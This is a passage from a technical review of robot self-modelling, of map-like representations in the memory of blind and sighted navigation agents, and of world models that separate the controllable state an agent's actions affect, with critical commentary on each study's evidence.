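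With 1,000 observations, the number of joints accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the self-model helped. A robot could learn to jump using the same model, with no new data. On a real robot with 12 joints, the self-model improved walking by 3,000%.

Percentages like that one are hard to interpret, because the real robot without a self-model never managed to walk forward. For example, walking 155 centimetres would be a 3,000% improvement on a robot that shuffled 5 centimetres, but only a 1,450% improvement on one that shuffled 10. Complicated robots are most likely to fail with so little data, so the measure may exaggerate the trend. Six robots are also a small sample, and provide only weak support for Kwiatkowski and colleagues' suggestion that the same advantage contributed to the origin of self-awareness in humans.

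### Distance to the body's surface

A model that predicts only the position of the gripper can't tell a planner whether the elbow will hit a shelf on the way. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, which *Science Robotics* published in 2022, therefore modelled the whole body of a four-jointed arm. Their network takes a point in space $x$ and the joint angles $a$, and returns the distance from that point to the nearest part of the robot's surface:

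$$d = F\big(C(x),\,K(a)\big)$$

Here $C$ processes the point, $K$ processes the joint angles, and $F$ combines the two. A distance of zero means that the surface of the arm would pass through that point. The robot learned this function as follows:

1. The arm moves to random joint angles, and five depth cameras record its surface from the sides and from above.
2. Software merges the five recordings into one cloud of points.
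3. Training pushes the network's output towards zero at the recorded points and away from zero elsewhere. It also requires the output to change at the rate a true distance would, by one centimetre for every centimetre travelled straight away from the surface.
4. After training, the network needs only the joint angles to predict where the whole body is.

The real arm took about eight seconds to produce each of 7,888 examples, or more than 17 hours in all. The resulting model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace.

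The network is differentiable, so a program can calculate how its output would change with a small change in any input, which makes the network useful for planning. For example, suppose a thin rod one metre long turns about one end, and a target lies 80 centimetres from that end, in the direction of 60 degrees. The distance from the rod to the target is $0.8 \sin 30° = 0.40$ metres when the rod is at 30 degrees, and 0.388 metres when it is at 31 degrees. Because the distance is shrinking, the program keeps turning the joint the same way until the distance reaches zero at 60 degrees. A real arm has several joints, but the program can calculate the rate of change for all of them at once, and nobody has to write down the arm's geometry.

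Chen and colleagues combined the model with a standard search program to plan paths around obstacles. The program rejects any pose in which the predicted body touches an obstacle. In 100 simulated tasks, it found 95 paths that the model predicted to be safe, and the simulated arm followed 92 of them without a collision.

Learning to model the whole body also gave the network knowledge of the joints that helped predict the gripper's position. The researchers reused $K$, the part that processes joint angles, and trained a small addition to make this prediction. Its average error was about 0.5 centimetres, compared with 1.3 centimetres for a network of the same design trained from scratch.

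The model could also diagnose certain kinds of damage. In one test, the researchers unplugged a motor, which left its joint stuck at 90 degrees. The program searched for the joint angles that best explained the body shape the cameras recorded. It inferred an angle of about 90 degrees for that joint whatever the command, so it classified the motor as broken. In another test, the researchers attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The inferred angles matched the commands, but the predicted shape still didn't match the recorded one, so the program classified the fault as a change to the body. The researchers had supplied these two possible diagnoses, and the method can't yet handle both faults at once.

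After either change, the model needed about 50 new examples and eight minutes of further training, much less time than the 2006 robot needed. But the arm's first model had taken thousands of examples and about a day of training, while the 2006 robot had used 16 movements.

### One ordinary camera

The earlier approach required five calibrated depth cameras. *High-Degrees-of-Freedom Dynamic Neural Fields for Robot Self-Modeling and Motion Planning* (Schulze and Lipson, 2023) removed the need for depth measurements, at least for a simulated arm with seven joints. Its method relies on the fact that turning the robot on its base gives a fixed camera the same views as moving the camera around the robot. The predicted surface was off by an average of about 2% of the workspace, nearly as good as the result with depth cameras, but the outer hulls of the predicted and true bodies overlapped by only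 57%.

Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, did the same with real arms and one ordinary camera. They recorded 12,000 small images of a four-jointed arm in different poses and reduced each one to a silhouette. For any point in space, their network predicts whether the robot occupies it ($\sigma$) and whether the camera can see it ($\alpha$). To predict a pixel, the program adds up the products along the line of sight from the camera:

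$$\hat m = \sum_k \sigma_k\,\alpha_k$$

Training compares the predicted silhouette with the real one. With the finished model, an arm followed a spiral path and moved around obstacles. The researchers then replaced one link with a bent copy. The resulting mismatch between real and predicted images revealed the damage, and retraining on new images corrected the model.

Hu and colleagues describe the method as free of prior knowledge of how the robot moves, but this isn't quite true. Before a point reaches the network, the program rotates it to cancel the effect of the first two joints:

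$$x' = \big(R_{\text{pitch}}(a_1)\,R_{\text{yaw}}(a_0)\big)^{-1}x$$

Engineers supplied the motion of two of the four joints, and the network had to learn the other two. The team scored the predictions only against 2D images, so a body model that was wrong about depth could still have scored well.

The silhouettes came from a simple rule that picks out the robot by its colour, which works for a dark arm against a plain background. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, built a similar arm and put it in front of leaves, pigeons and an ordinary laboratory. They scored each extracted silhouette by its overlap with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The colour rule scored between 0.15 and 0.25, while a network trained to separate the robot from its surroundings scored between 0.67 and 0.71.

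Blurred or noisy images also multiplied the body model's error by three to five. This apparently made it less accurate than looking up the most similar pose in the training images, though filtering out the noise restored most of the accuracy. The network that produced the improved silhouettes learned from images in which the robot's pixels were already marked, so the engineers had identified the robot in the picture before the self-modelling began.

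(A camera can also ride on the robot. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, trained a self-model of a 12-jointed robot from a single first-person view. It predicts how the robot will move rather than what shape it has.)

### What a small change in command will move

All the models of body shape above need accurate joint angles, which a soft robot can't provide. A rubber finger bends along its whole length, so it has no joints to measure, and its response to a command changes as the material wears. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, which *Nature* published in 2025, replaced the joint angles with a picture. From a single image $I$, their network predicts how each point $x$ on the robot will move after a small change $\delta u$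 in the motor commands:

$$\delta x = J(x, I)\,\delta u$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ has one column for each command. Suppose one command turns the joint at the base of a stiff finger, and the fingertip is 10 centimetres from that joint. A change of 0.05 radians moves the fingertip about 5 millimetres and a point halfway along the finger about 2.5 millimetres. The command doesn't move the thumb, so its column of $J$ is zero everywhere on the thumb. A network that predicts these movements correctly has learned which command controls which part of the body.

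In training, the robot carries out random commands for two to three hours while 12 cameras film it. The system uses one camera's view to predict how the robot's motion will look from another camera, then compares the prediction with that camera's recording. Once trained, it needs only one camera. To produce a desired movement, it searches for the command change whose predicted effect is closest to that movement, then takes a new image and repeats. MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* reports that this loop runs about 12 times a second.

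The same method worked on four very different robots. It brought each joint of a rigid, 16-jointed hand to within 3 degrees of its target, and each fingertip to within 4 millimetres. A cheap arm with loosely fitting parts drew shapes in the air with an average error of less than 6 millimetres. The method also controlled an air-powered hand and a soft, wrist-like platform. When the researchers glued a rod with 350 grams of weights to the platform, it tilted visibly, but the system still came within about 7 millimetres of its target without retraining. The network hadn't learned about the weights, but the system could correct for them because each new image showed how far the platform still had to move.

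The method fails when a picture doesn't contain the necessary information. Li and colleagues give the example of a legged robot whose foot may or may not be touching the ground. If it is, pushing with that leg moves the whole body, and if it isn't, only the leg moves, but the two cases can look the same in a picture.

### Good pictures and wrong joints

Later models produced much more realistic pictures of the robot. *Self-Modeling Robots by Photographing* (Hu, Yu and Tan, 2024) represents the body as thousands of small coloured ellipsoids, grouped into links that move separately. The method uses ordinary images without depth measurements. But a model that learns from images can reproduce them well without learning exactly how the joints move.

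Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, measured how large this problem can be. They made two models of the same simulated arm, using the same ellipsoids and changing only the positions and directions of the joints' axes. One model had learned its axes from images. For the other, they moved one joint at a time and worked out that joint's axis from the gripper's path.

| | Axes from images | Axes from gripper positions |
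| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in predicted gripper position | 34.19 mm | 2.49 mm |
| Average miss according to the model itself | about 0.03 mm | about 0.03 mm |
| Average miss when the arm carried out the command | 7.64 mm | 2.28 mm |

The two models' images were almost equally good, differing by 0.55 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, or about 13% in squared pixel error. Changing the background from white to black reversed their ranking. The second row is also a reason for caution in planning, since a planner can find a solution that is nearly perfect in an inaccurate model.

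More training on images would not necessarily help. On a simulated four-legged robot, the learned axes for 3 of the 12 joints matched the images better than the true axes did. Symmetry is one reason images can mislead, since a plain cylinder looks the same as it turns about its own axis.

On a real six-jointed arm, the model with measured axes predicted the gripper's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated version of the arm's standard model. This shows only that a learned body model can predict better than an engineered one, because neither model was trained on images. The learned model was not more accurate at reaching. On the 12 targets for which both models found a solution, it missed by a median of 6.0 millimetres, compared with 4.8 for the standard model. Chen and Tan also had to tell their program which joints were attached to each other.

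### Which silhouette is mine?

Hu's robot arm was the only moving thing in its camera's view. A humanoid in a workplace may share the view with people or other robots of the same model, in which case it must identify its own body before it can learn what that body looks like. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addressed both identifying the body and learning its appearance, using a robot with 29 joints and a fixed camera about two metres in front of it.

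Nobody told the program which figure was the robot or gave it a description of the robot's body. It relied on the fact that the robot's joint angles at a given moment fit one of the silhouettes in the current picture, and probably fit none in a picture from another time. The training works like this:

1. An existing image program cuts out the two silhouettes in each picture. The system scales and centres them so that size and position give nothing away.
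2. One network turns the joint angles and the direction the robot is facing into a short list of numbers, $f$. Another turns each silhouette into a list of the same length, $v_1$ or $v_2$.
3. The system measures how well each silhouette fits the joint angles, $s_k = f \cdot v_k$, and blends the two lists in favour of the better fit:

$$b = \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau}+e^{s_2/\tau}}$$

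4. Training rewards the networks for matching each set of joint angles to the blend from the same moment, out of a batch of $B = 32$ moments:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{f_i\cdot b_i/\tau'}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_i\cdot b_j/\tau'}}$$

A person's outline doesn't depend on the robot's joint angles, so blending it in makes the right moment harder to identify. Training therefore shifts the weight towards the robot's own silhouette. After training, the system chooses whichever silhouette fits better.

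The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the blend favors the silhouette that fits better. With the team's value of 0.003, a silhouette that fits better by 0.01 gets 97% of the weight. With a value of 0.3, it would get 51%, and the person's outline would contribute almost as much as the robot's. Accuracy fell to 69% at that setting.

The table shows how often each system chose the right silhouette. Guessing would be right half the time.

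| System | Real robot beside a person | Simulated robot beside an identical one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching network | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| Matching network with equal blending | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |

The second column matters more because a network has to use the joint angles when the robot is beside an identical one, whereas beside a person it could succeed by learning what robots look like. The 99.69% may be slightly inflated, because it is also the best result in the team's comparison of different settings, but the gap to the other systems is far too large for this to explain.

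The last four systems, vision-language models given the scene and the joint angles but no training on the task, mostly scored near chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that such models can't link a set of joint angles to the body it describes. That is plausible for the identical robots, since 29 angles are hard to interpret without knowing how each joint is mounted. But GPT-5.5 scored below chance even when the only other figure was a person, where it could have done well just by choosing the robot. Perhaps it misinterpreted the question, in which case its score is weak evidence about whether it can link angles to bodies.

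The matching network compares postures at a single moment, whereas Nico compared the timing of movements. The network would have no basis for choosing between two identical robots that held the same pose and faced the same way. The experiment avoided this situation by pairing robots whose poses were unrelated. Robots carrying out the same routine side by side would be a harder test.

### Ghost bodies

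The researchers then used the chosen silhouettes to train a model of the robot's body, similar to the one Hu's team built. To test how much this second stage depends on the first, they replaced some of the robot's silhouettes with the other figure's. They scored the overlap between the predicted and true body from 0 to 1.

| Silhouettes that were really the robot's | Overlap with the true body |
| --- | --- |
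| 100% | 0.902 |
| 90% | 0.867 |
| 80% | 0.770 |
| 70% | 0.716 |
| 60% | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.107 |

The system's own choices also gave 0.902. When a few silhouettes were wrong, the model still had the right general shape but included a faint "ghost" body where the other figure stood. When more were wrong, the model no longer clearly separated the two bodies. A planner that used such a model would treat the other body as part of the robot and try to keep it from hitting furniture. These errors were random. A system that consistently mistook one posture for another might instead produce a model that was accurate in most poses and badly wrong in a few.

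Chen and colleagues write that a robot's representation of its body can "emerge" from experience, meaning without labels or a body plan. This is an advance on the colour rule and the marked images, but engineers still chose to train one network to match joint angles to silhouettes and another to output the shape of a body. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, by contrast, found a group of stable neurons in robots with no self-model. Nobody had set out to produce a self in that network, and it is unclear whether it has one. According to Columbia Engineering, Lipson, whose laboratory produced most of the earlier models, describes self-modelling as "a primitive form of self-awareness," but "trivial compared to that of humans."

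To touch a small lamp on a table, the humanoid used its model to adjust the seven joint angles of its left arm until the predicted hand position reached the target. Its hand came within 10 centimetres, close enough to switch on the lamp, in 44 of 50 trials. When the lamp was behind a board with a round hole, the robot found a way through in 10 of 14 trials. It could also copy a person's whole-body poses with an average error of 3.6 centimetres, but it needed external support because the model predicts where the body will be but not whether it will fall.

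## Maps in the memory of blind and sighted navigation agents, 2020–2026

The humanoid that switched on the lamp had a model of its body because engineers had trained a network to produce one. By contrast, navigation agents around 2020 had no module for building a map and were not explicitly trained to build one, yet they navigated unfamiliar houses almost perfectly, and nobody knew how.

In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained navigation agents in scans of real buildings. Each episode put a simulated robot in a random spot and gave it a destination, such as 5 metres north and 10 metres east. The robot had a depth camera and a sensor that reported its position and heading relative to its starting point. It trained for 2.5 billion steps, which would take 80 years at one step per second. In buildings it had never seen, the best version failed in about one in a thousand episodes.

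Its routes were also nearly as short as possible. The usual measure of this is

$$\text{SPL} = S\,\frac{\ell}{\max(\ell,\,p)}$$

where $S$ is 1 if the agent stops within 20 centimetres of the destination and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ is the length of the shortest route, and $p$ is the length of the agent's own route. "Path efficiency" below means the average of this score. An agent that walks 16 metres when 10 would do scores 62.5%, and one that never arrives scores 0. The best agent came within about 3% of a perfect score, which leaves almost no room for dead ends or wrong turns.

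The team suspected that the agent had learned regularities in the way people lay out homes and offices. To test this, they trained a version without a camera, which had little besides those regularities to rely on. On routes of 20 to 25 metres, its path efficiency was 30%, compared with 95% for the version with a camera, so regular floor plans couldn't explain the success on long routes. They also removed the position sensor from an agent with an ordinary colour camera. After the full 2.5 billion steps, its path efficiency was only 15%, so it had not learned to replace the position sensor with sight.

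### Bumping into walls

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, returned to agents without a camera, which can learn about a building during an episode only from their own movements. The agent could step forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. It used an ordinary LSTM and was rewarded for getting closer to the destination and for stopping there.

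On 1,008 routes in 18 unfamiliar buildings, the agent reached the destination 95.1% of the time, with a path efficiency of 62.9%. For comparison, the team wrote a program that heads straight for the destination and follows the wall whenever it hits one. They also told the program whether to turn left or right at each wall, which the agent was never told. The program always arrived, but its path efficiency was 46%.

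The agent also spent most of its time near walls, although the reward favoured short routes. It seems to have done this because it didn't know the building. Agents that the team trained in a single building with fixed coordinates took the shortest routes without following walls, but failed every time in other buildings. They had presumably stored that one building's floor plan in their weights, which doesn't help an agent that enters a new building in each episode.

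To follow a wall, the agent has to detect when it hits one. It had no touch sensor, but it could infer a collision by comparing how far a forward step should have taken it with how far it actually moved. A linear probe on the agent's recurrent state detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe using only ten of the state's 3,072 numbers was still 96% accurate. In a plot of those ten numbers, collisions, successful forward steps, left turns and right turns formed separate groups.

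The probe found information about the effects of the agent's own actions, although nobody had given the agent labels for those effects. But Wijmans and colleagues compared the probe's score with guessing, not with an untrained network, which would also receive the last action and the current position. They also didn't silence the ten neurons to see whether the agent stopped following walls, so the evidence that the agent used those neurons is indirect.

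### A thousand steps of memory

The team next tested how far back the agent's memory needed to go by rebuilding its recurrent state at every step from only the most recent observations. With a single observation, the agent almost never reached its destination. Performance improved until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average.

Every observation included the agent's position and destination, so an agent with a short memory still had both. It lost its history, including where it had hit walls. With a memory of only one observation, it couldn't even compare its position before and after a step.

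The figure of 1,000 steps is approximate because a network trained with a long memory may perform badly when that memory is shortened. Agents trained with a limited memory from the start did better than the agent whose memory was shortened to the same length after training. Even so, agents trained with 256 steps of memory, the longest limit the team could feasibly train, did not match an agent with unlimited memory.

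### Giving the memory to another agent

To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues transplanted it into a second agent of the same design. After the first agent reached its destination, the second began at the original starting point, with the first agent's final recurrent state as its initial state. The researchers had trained the second agent to navigate with such transplants, but had not trained the first to produce a memory useful to another agent.

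The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. The controls change how one should read that gap. A second agent that started with an empty memory scored about 72%. So did one that received the memory of an untrained network that the team had led along the same route. The transplanted memory was therefore worth about 13 points, not 22. (Some of the remaining difference comes from the scoring. The team dropped the routes on which the first agent had failed, which by itself would raise the first agent's average to about 66%.)

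The control with the untrained network is important because networks with random recurrent weights often did as well as trained ones in the earlier experiments with remembered cues and timed intervals. Here, transplanting the random network's memory did not help, so training must have produced whatever made the trained network's memory useful.

The second agent saved distance mainly by leaving out detours. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62% of the first agent's routes contained at least one loop, and the average loop took 101 steps. The second agent also crossed floor that the first had never visited, for example by cutting across a room instead of following two of its sides, but this effect was small. On routes where the first agent had done worse than average, the second agent was on average 32 centimetres, or slightly more than one step, from the nearest point of the first agent's path.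 The memory worked equally well for the journey back, on which that distance was 55 centimetres.

However, the second agent learned to read the memory, much as a probe does. Its success shows that the memory held useful information about the building, but not that the first agent used that information. The shortened memories are better evidence of use because they affected the first agent's behaviour.

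Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, describe an agent that moves through 10-by-10 mazes and sees only a 3-by-3 patch. Whenever it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory, the network's recurrent state, intact, and its routes get shorter with each attempt. In 10,000 unfamiliar mazes, it reached the goal 96% of the time. When Jin and Jia disturbed the directions in the network's activity that corresponded most closely to the agent's paths, its routes doubled in length and its success rate halved.

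The agent evidently relies on those directions, but what they represent is less clear. Jin and Jia took much of their data from agents repeating the same efficient loop. On that loop, each place has one direction of travel and one next move, so a signal for any of the three looks like a signal for the others. The start and the goal also stayed the same between attempts, so the agent could improve by remembering a sequence of turns.

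### A floor plan or a tidied route

A memory for a route can be much simpler than a map. To look for a map directly, Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the blind agent's final memory, marking each square as free or blocked. They scored it only on places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, in buildings that neither network had seen. The score was the area shared by the predicted and true plans, divided by the total area that either covered.

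The average overlap was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with an untrained network's. If both plans marked 100 squares as free, they would share about 49 squares at the first score and 22 at the second. The decoded plans were therefore rough, but training the agent had clearly improved them. Some of the detail came from the drawing network, which had learned what buildings usually look like. For instance, when the agent had walked along one wall, the network often drew a parallel wall opposite, as in a corridor.

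The memory also held less information about detours. The team trained decoders to recover from it where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. At 100 steps back, the average error was 1 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given a memory from a different trip. The errors were larger for places the agent had visited on a detour. This helps to explain the second agent's shortcuts, since a memory with few traces of a detour is unlikely to lead it to repeat one.

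The blind agent's decoders predicted its future position better than chance 10 steps ahead, but not further. Probes on the foragers of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, which were trained with a position label, predicted position much further ahead. The blind agent's decoders made their largest errors when it was about to turn back, which makes sense because an agent that could foresee a dead end would avoid it.

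A record of points along the first agent's route, with the detours removed, could explain many of these results. Such a record would work in both directions and let the drawing network infer that the floor near the route was free. A better test for a map would be to send the second agent to the far end of one of the first agent's detours. It should go there efficiently if the memory contains a plan of the building, but it will have to search if the memory contains only the route without detours.

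Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They acknowledge that their results don't meet the stricter definition of a "cognitive map" that John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed in 1978. That definition requires an animal to work out for itself where it is starting from and reach a goal from any starting place.

### A position supplied at every step

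The blind agent did not have to do path integration, the hard part of navigating without sight, because its input at every step included its exact position and heading relative to its starting point. The study describes this as sensing "egomotion", the agent's own movement, but the system added up the movements before they reached the network. In the terms used here, the agent's self-location was built in, while its map emerged. Wijmans and colleagues make much the same distinction when they write that their agents learn mapping when they are given their location.

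The supplied position also makes a map easier to build. If the agent hits a wall 3 metres north and 2 metres east of its starting point, its input at that moment contains those coordinates. The network can store them unchanged because they stay correct wherever the agent goes next.

In a further experiment, the team again gave a second agent the first agent's memory, but kept its position sensor at zero, so it had to track its position from its own actions, including any that ended in a collision. It often succeeded on routes of up to about 5 metres. This suggests that an agent can learn from reward to track its own position over short distances, as the agents on the dark track did. But the team had also rewarded it for turning towards the correct route, and on return journeys it could make progress by turning round and walking forward.

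### When the agent can see

The original puzzle concerned agents with cameras, so Wijmans and colleagues also looked for maps in the memory of a sighted agent. Transplanting its memory would have revealed little because its routes were already almost as short as possible, so they again trained a network to draw floor plans from the memory.

| Memory | Measure | Trained agent | Untrained network |
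| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind agent | Overlap | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Sighted agent | Overlap | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Sighted agent | Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

The untrained network gave better plans than the trained agent by one measure and worse ones by the other, and the team concluded that the evidence was inconclusive. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on free squares and the accuracy on blocked ones. It may be the more informative measure here. A decoder that marked every square as free would have a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, but if 43% of the squares really were free, its overlap would still be 43%. The untrained network's scores are close to that pattern. (The scores for blind and sighted agents aren't directly comparable, because they come from different sets of buildings.)

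Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that agents learn to build maps only when the task has no easier solution. An agent with a depth camera can see a doorway and steer towards it, so it gains little from remembering every wall, whereas a blind agent that forgets a wall will hit it again. Wijmans and colleagues also point out that a sighted agent might keep a sparser record, such as which rooms connect to which, and fill in the details by looking. A network trained to draw floor plans could easily miss this kind of record.

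That study did not vary how much an agent could see. One could train agents whose cameras reach 5 metres, 1 metre and 25 centimetres, and decode a floor plan from each agent's memory. If the conjecture is right, the advantage of trained memory over untrained memory should grow as the range shrinks.

### Six units that looked like self-location

In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) examined two kinds of sighted agent in simulated rooms. One searched for a named object, and the other went to a given point, using a sensor that reported the point's distance and direction. A person recorded routes that included deliberate collisions and repeat visits. The team led trained and untrained networks along these same routes and fitted decoders to the networks' recurrent states.

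The results for the object-seeking agents fit the conjecture fairly well. Collisions were hard to decode from these agents, though they had been easy to decode from the blind one. In the better of the two object-seeking agents, the decoders could tell whether the floor just ahead was free (with an AUC of 0.75) and whether the agent had visited a place before, both better than with untrained networks. They recovered its distance from the starting point no better than with untrained networks. However, these agents had no position sensor to detect a failed step, and even the better one found its object in only 46% of episodes. Collisions may therefore have been hard to decode because the agents lacked the means or the skill to represent them, rather than the need.

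Decoders could recover the point-seeking agents' distance from the starting point, but they seemed to rely partly on units that encoded the distance to the target. As in the corridor, this result may not show self-location, because on a direct route the distance remaining gives clues to the distance covered.

Dwivedi and colleagues then fixed the 50 units that mattered most to this decoder at their average values. The agent's success rate fell almost to zero, whereas fixing 50 random units had almost no effect. This does not establish that the agent relied on its distance from the start, because six of the 50 units were also among the most useful for decoding the distance to the target, and removing only those six drastically reduced performance. When a unit carries information about several quantities, silencing it can show that the agent needs the unit, but not which quantity the agent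 needs.

In point-seeking agents with a ready-made image network, decoders given the camera input predicted which nearby places were free just as well before navigation training as after it. With the camera blanked out, the decoders did best for the places behind the agent. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that a change in the distance to the target shows that the agent has just moved, so the place behind it, where it was a moment ago, must be free.

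### Remembering what one saw before turning

A blind agent finds a wall only by touching it, at a position that is already in its input. A camera shows walls at a distance and relative to the robot, and those relative positions change whenever the robot moves. If the robot moves by $d$ and then turns, a point it remembers at $p$ is now at

$$p' = R\,(p - d)$$

where $R$ is the rotation that accounts for the turn. A doorway 3 metres ahead will be 2 metres to the left after the robot walks forward 1 metre and turns right by 90 degrees. A robot that remembers ten things relative to itself has to update all ten at every step, or else convert each of them to fixed coordinates using its own position and heading.

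In *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) tested four recurrent networks: the LSTM, the GRU and two newer designs. All four remembered sequences well but were worse at combining observations from different viewpoints, especially when the robot moved and turned quickly. The team modified the LSTM and GRU to make combining these observations easier to learn. The change improved performance on long routes by 23.5% overall, and the resulting agent did 29.6% better than one with an explicit map. The policy also worked on a real robot that had legs, wheels and a single forward-facing stereo camera.

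Yang and colleagues write that the map-like information in blind agents' memories does not extend to agents with visual input. The evidence doesn't fully support this claim, because the results for sighted agents were mixed. But their experiments suggest another explanation for those results. Sighted agents may benefit from a map, and an ordinary LSTM may be bad at building one from images. Decoding floor plans from an agent with the modified memory could help to show whether sighted agents don't need a map or can't build one. If the plans were still no better than those decoded from an untrained network, lack of need would be the more likely explanation.

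### A real robot's motion and memory

Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, studied a sighted policy on a physical robot over 262 trips. A real robot doesn't do exactly what it is told at the moment it is told. After a command to stop, for example, a fast one keeps rolling for a while. Engineers usually deal with this by predicting the robot's motion and then correcting the prediction:

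$$\hat{x}_t = f(\hat{x}_{t-1},\,u_{t-1}) + K\,(y_t - \hat{y}_t)$$

Here $f$ predicts the new state from the previous estimate and the last command $u$, and $K$ sets how far to adjust that prediction when the sensor reading $y_t$ differs from the expected reading $\hat{y}_t$. If $f$ predicts that the robot has rolled 40 centimetres, the sensors indicate 30, and $K$ is 0.5, the estimate becomes 35.

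The policy had learned a motion model that predicted how the robot would move and used its sensors to correct the prediction. This counts as a self-model in the sense used here. The blind agent's collision signal may involve a similar but simpler comparison between the step the agent should have taken and the step it took.

Janny and colleagues could also decode maps of free and blocked space from the robot's memory, so a sighted agent can hold such information. How much of it is due to training depends on how well the same maps could be decoded from an untrained network, the comparison that left the simulated sighted agent's result inconclusive. The team also fitted probes for the robot's future position but did not find correct long-term plans in its memory. In this respect the robot resembles the blind agents more than the Sokoban agents, which see the whole board before they move.

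The study also found that reward alone does not teach the robot to locate itself by sight. This agrees with a 2019 result from Wijmans and colleagues, whose agent, with a colour camera and no position sensor, made little progress in 2.5 billion steps. The agents that did learn to recognise their location from images had trained in the same maze or on the same campus where researchers tested them. A new building has no familiar views, so the agent has to judge how far it has moved between successive images and add up those movements.

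## The agent's own state inside learned world models, 2022–2026

The real robot that Janny and colleagues tested learned to predict its own motion as a by-product of learning to navigate. In other agents, engineers train a network, called a world model, specifically to predict how the environment will change, usually given the agent's actions. The model also has to predict the agent's body and position, but nothing in the training marks them as the agent's own.

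David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) pioneered a design in which the policy works from a compressed version of each image. Dreamer, a series of agents that began in 2020, trains its policy on imagined experience. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning* sets out, Dreamer's world model has four main parts:

$$h_{t+1} = U(h_t, a_t, z_t), \quad z_t \sim E(h_t, o_t), \quad \hat z_t \sim P(h_t), \quad \hat o_t \sim D(h_t, \hat z_t)$$

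The recurrent state $h$ summarizes the past, and $z$ describes the present. The encoder $E$ computes $z$ when there is a real observation $o$. During imagination, $P$ predicts $z$ from $h$ alone, so the model can simulate a series of actions without new observations. The decoder $D$ turns $h$ and $z$ back into an image, which training compares with the real one. DreamerV2 was the first agent trained in imagination to outperform humans at Atari games.

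Training a world model to reconstruct images gives the agent no special weight. If a robot arm fills 2% of the image and a television behind it fills 20%, the television adds ten times as much to the training loss as the arm when their errors per pixel are equal. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares Dreamer, which reconstructs the image, with two newer versions that instead match an encoder's compressed representation of it. The newer versions don't have to reproduce every pixel, but their training doesn't give the agent extra weight either.

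### Predicting the first of several moves

One way to single out the agent is to separate what its actions affect from everything else. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, assume that the state of the world has two parts:

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t), \qquad e_{t+1} \sim T_e(e_t)$$

The controllable state $s$ depends on the agent's actions. The rest, $e$, changes by itself and never interacts with $s$. The agent sees only an image $x$ that mixes the two.

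Their method, AC-State, trains an encoder $f$ that turns each image into one of a limited number of codes. Like the attentive dynamics model that found the character in Atari games, it learns by predicting the agent's actions. But it predicts the first action of a sequence from the image before that action and an image $k$ steps later:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P\big(a_t \mid f(x_t),\, f(x_{t+k});\, k\big)$$

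Training draws $k$ at random between 1 and a maximum $K$. Among encoders that predict equally well, the method selects the one with the fewest codes. This bottleneck is necessary because an encoder that copied the whole image would also predict the actions.

### An arm in front of a television

Lamb and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that moved at random between positions in a three-by-three grid. The background contained flashing lights, a colour-changing lamp, four drinking-bird toys, a television playing a video at double speed and, at times, people moving about.

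If the arm is in the left-hand column and, two moves later, in the right-hand column, its first move must have been to the right. To make that move predictable, the encoder has to keep the arm's position in both images. The television picture doesn't help predict the move, because the robot chose its moves without regard to the programme. An encoder that distinguished nine arm positions and 100 television pictures would need 900 codes. An encoder that distinguished only the arm positions would need nine and predict the moves just as well, so the bottleneck favours it.

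After six hours and 14,000 images, the researchers fitted probes to recover the arm's true position from the codes. Guessing would be right about 11% of the time if the arm spent equal time in each position.

| Training objective | Accuracy for the arm's position |
| --- | --- |
| Redraw the current image | 20.82% |
| Predict the next image | 21.30% |
| Predict the action from consecutive images | 86.75% |
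| AC-State | 99.83% |

When the team trained a separate network to redraw the scene from AC-State's codes, the arm appeared in the right place and the television screen was blank.

### Why one step is not enough

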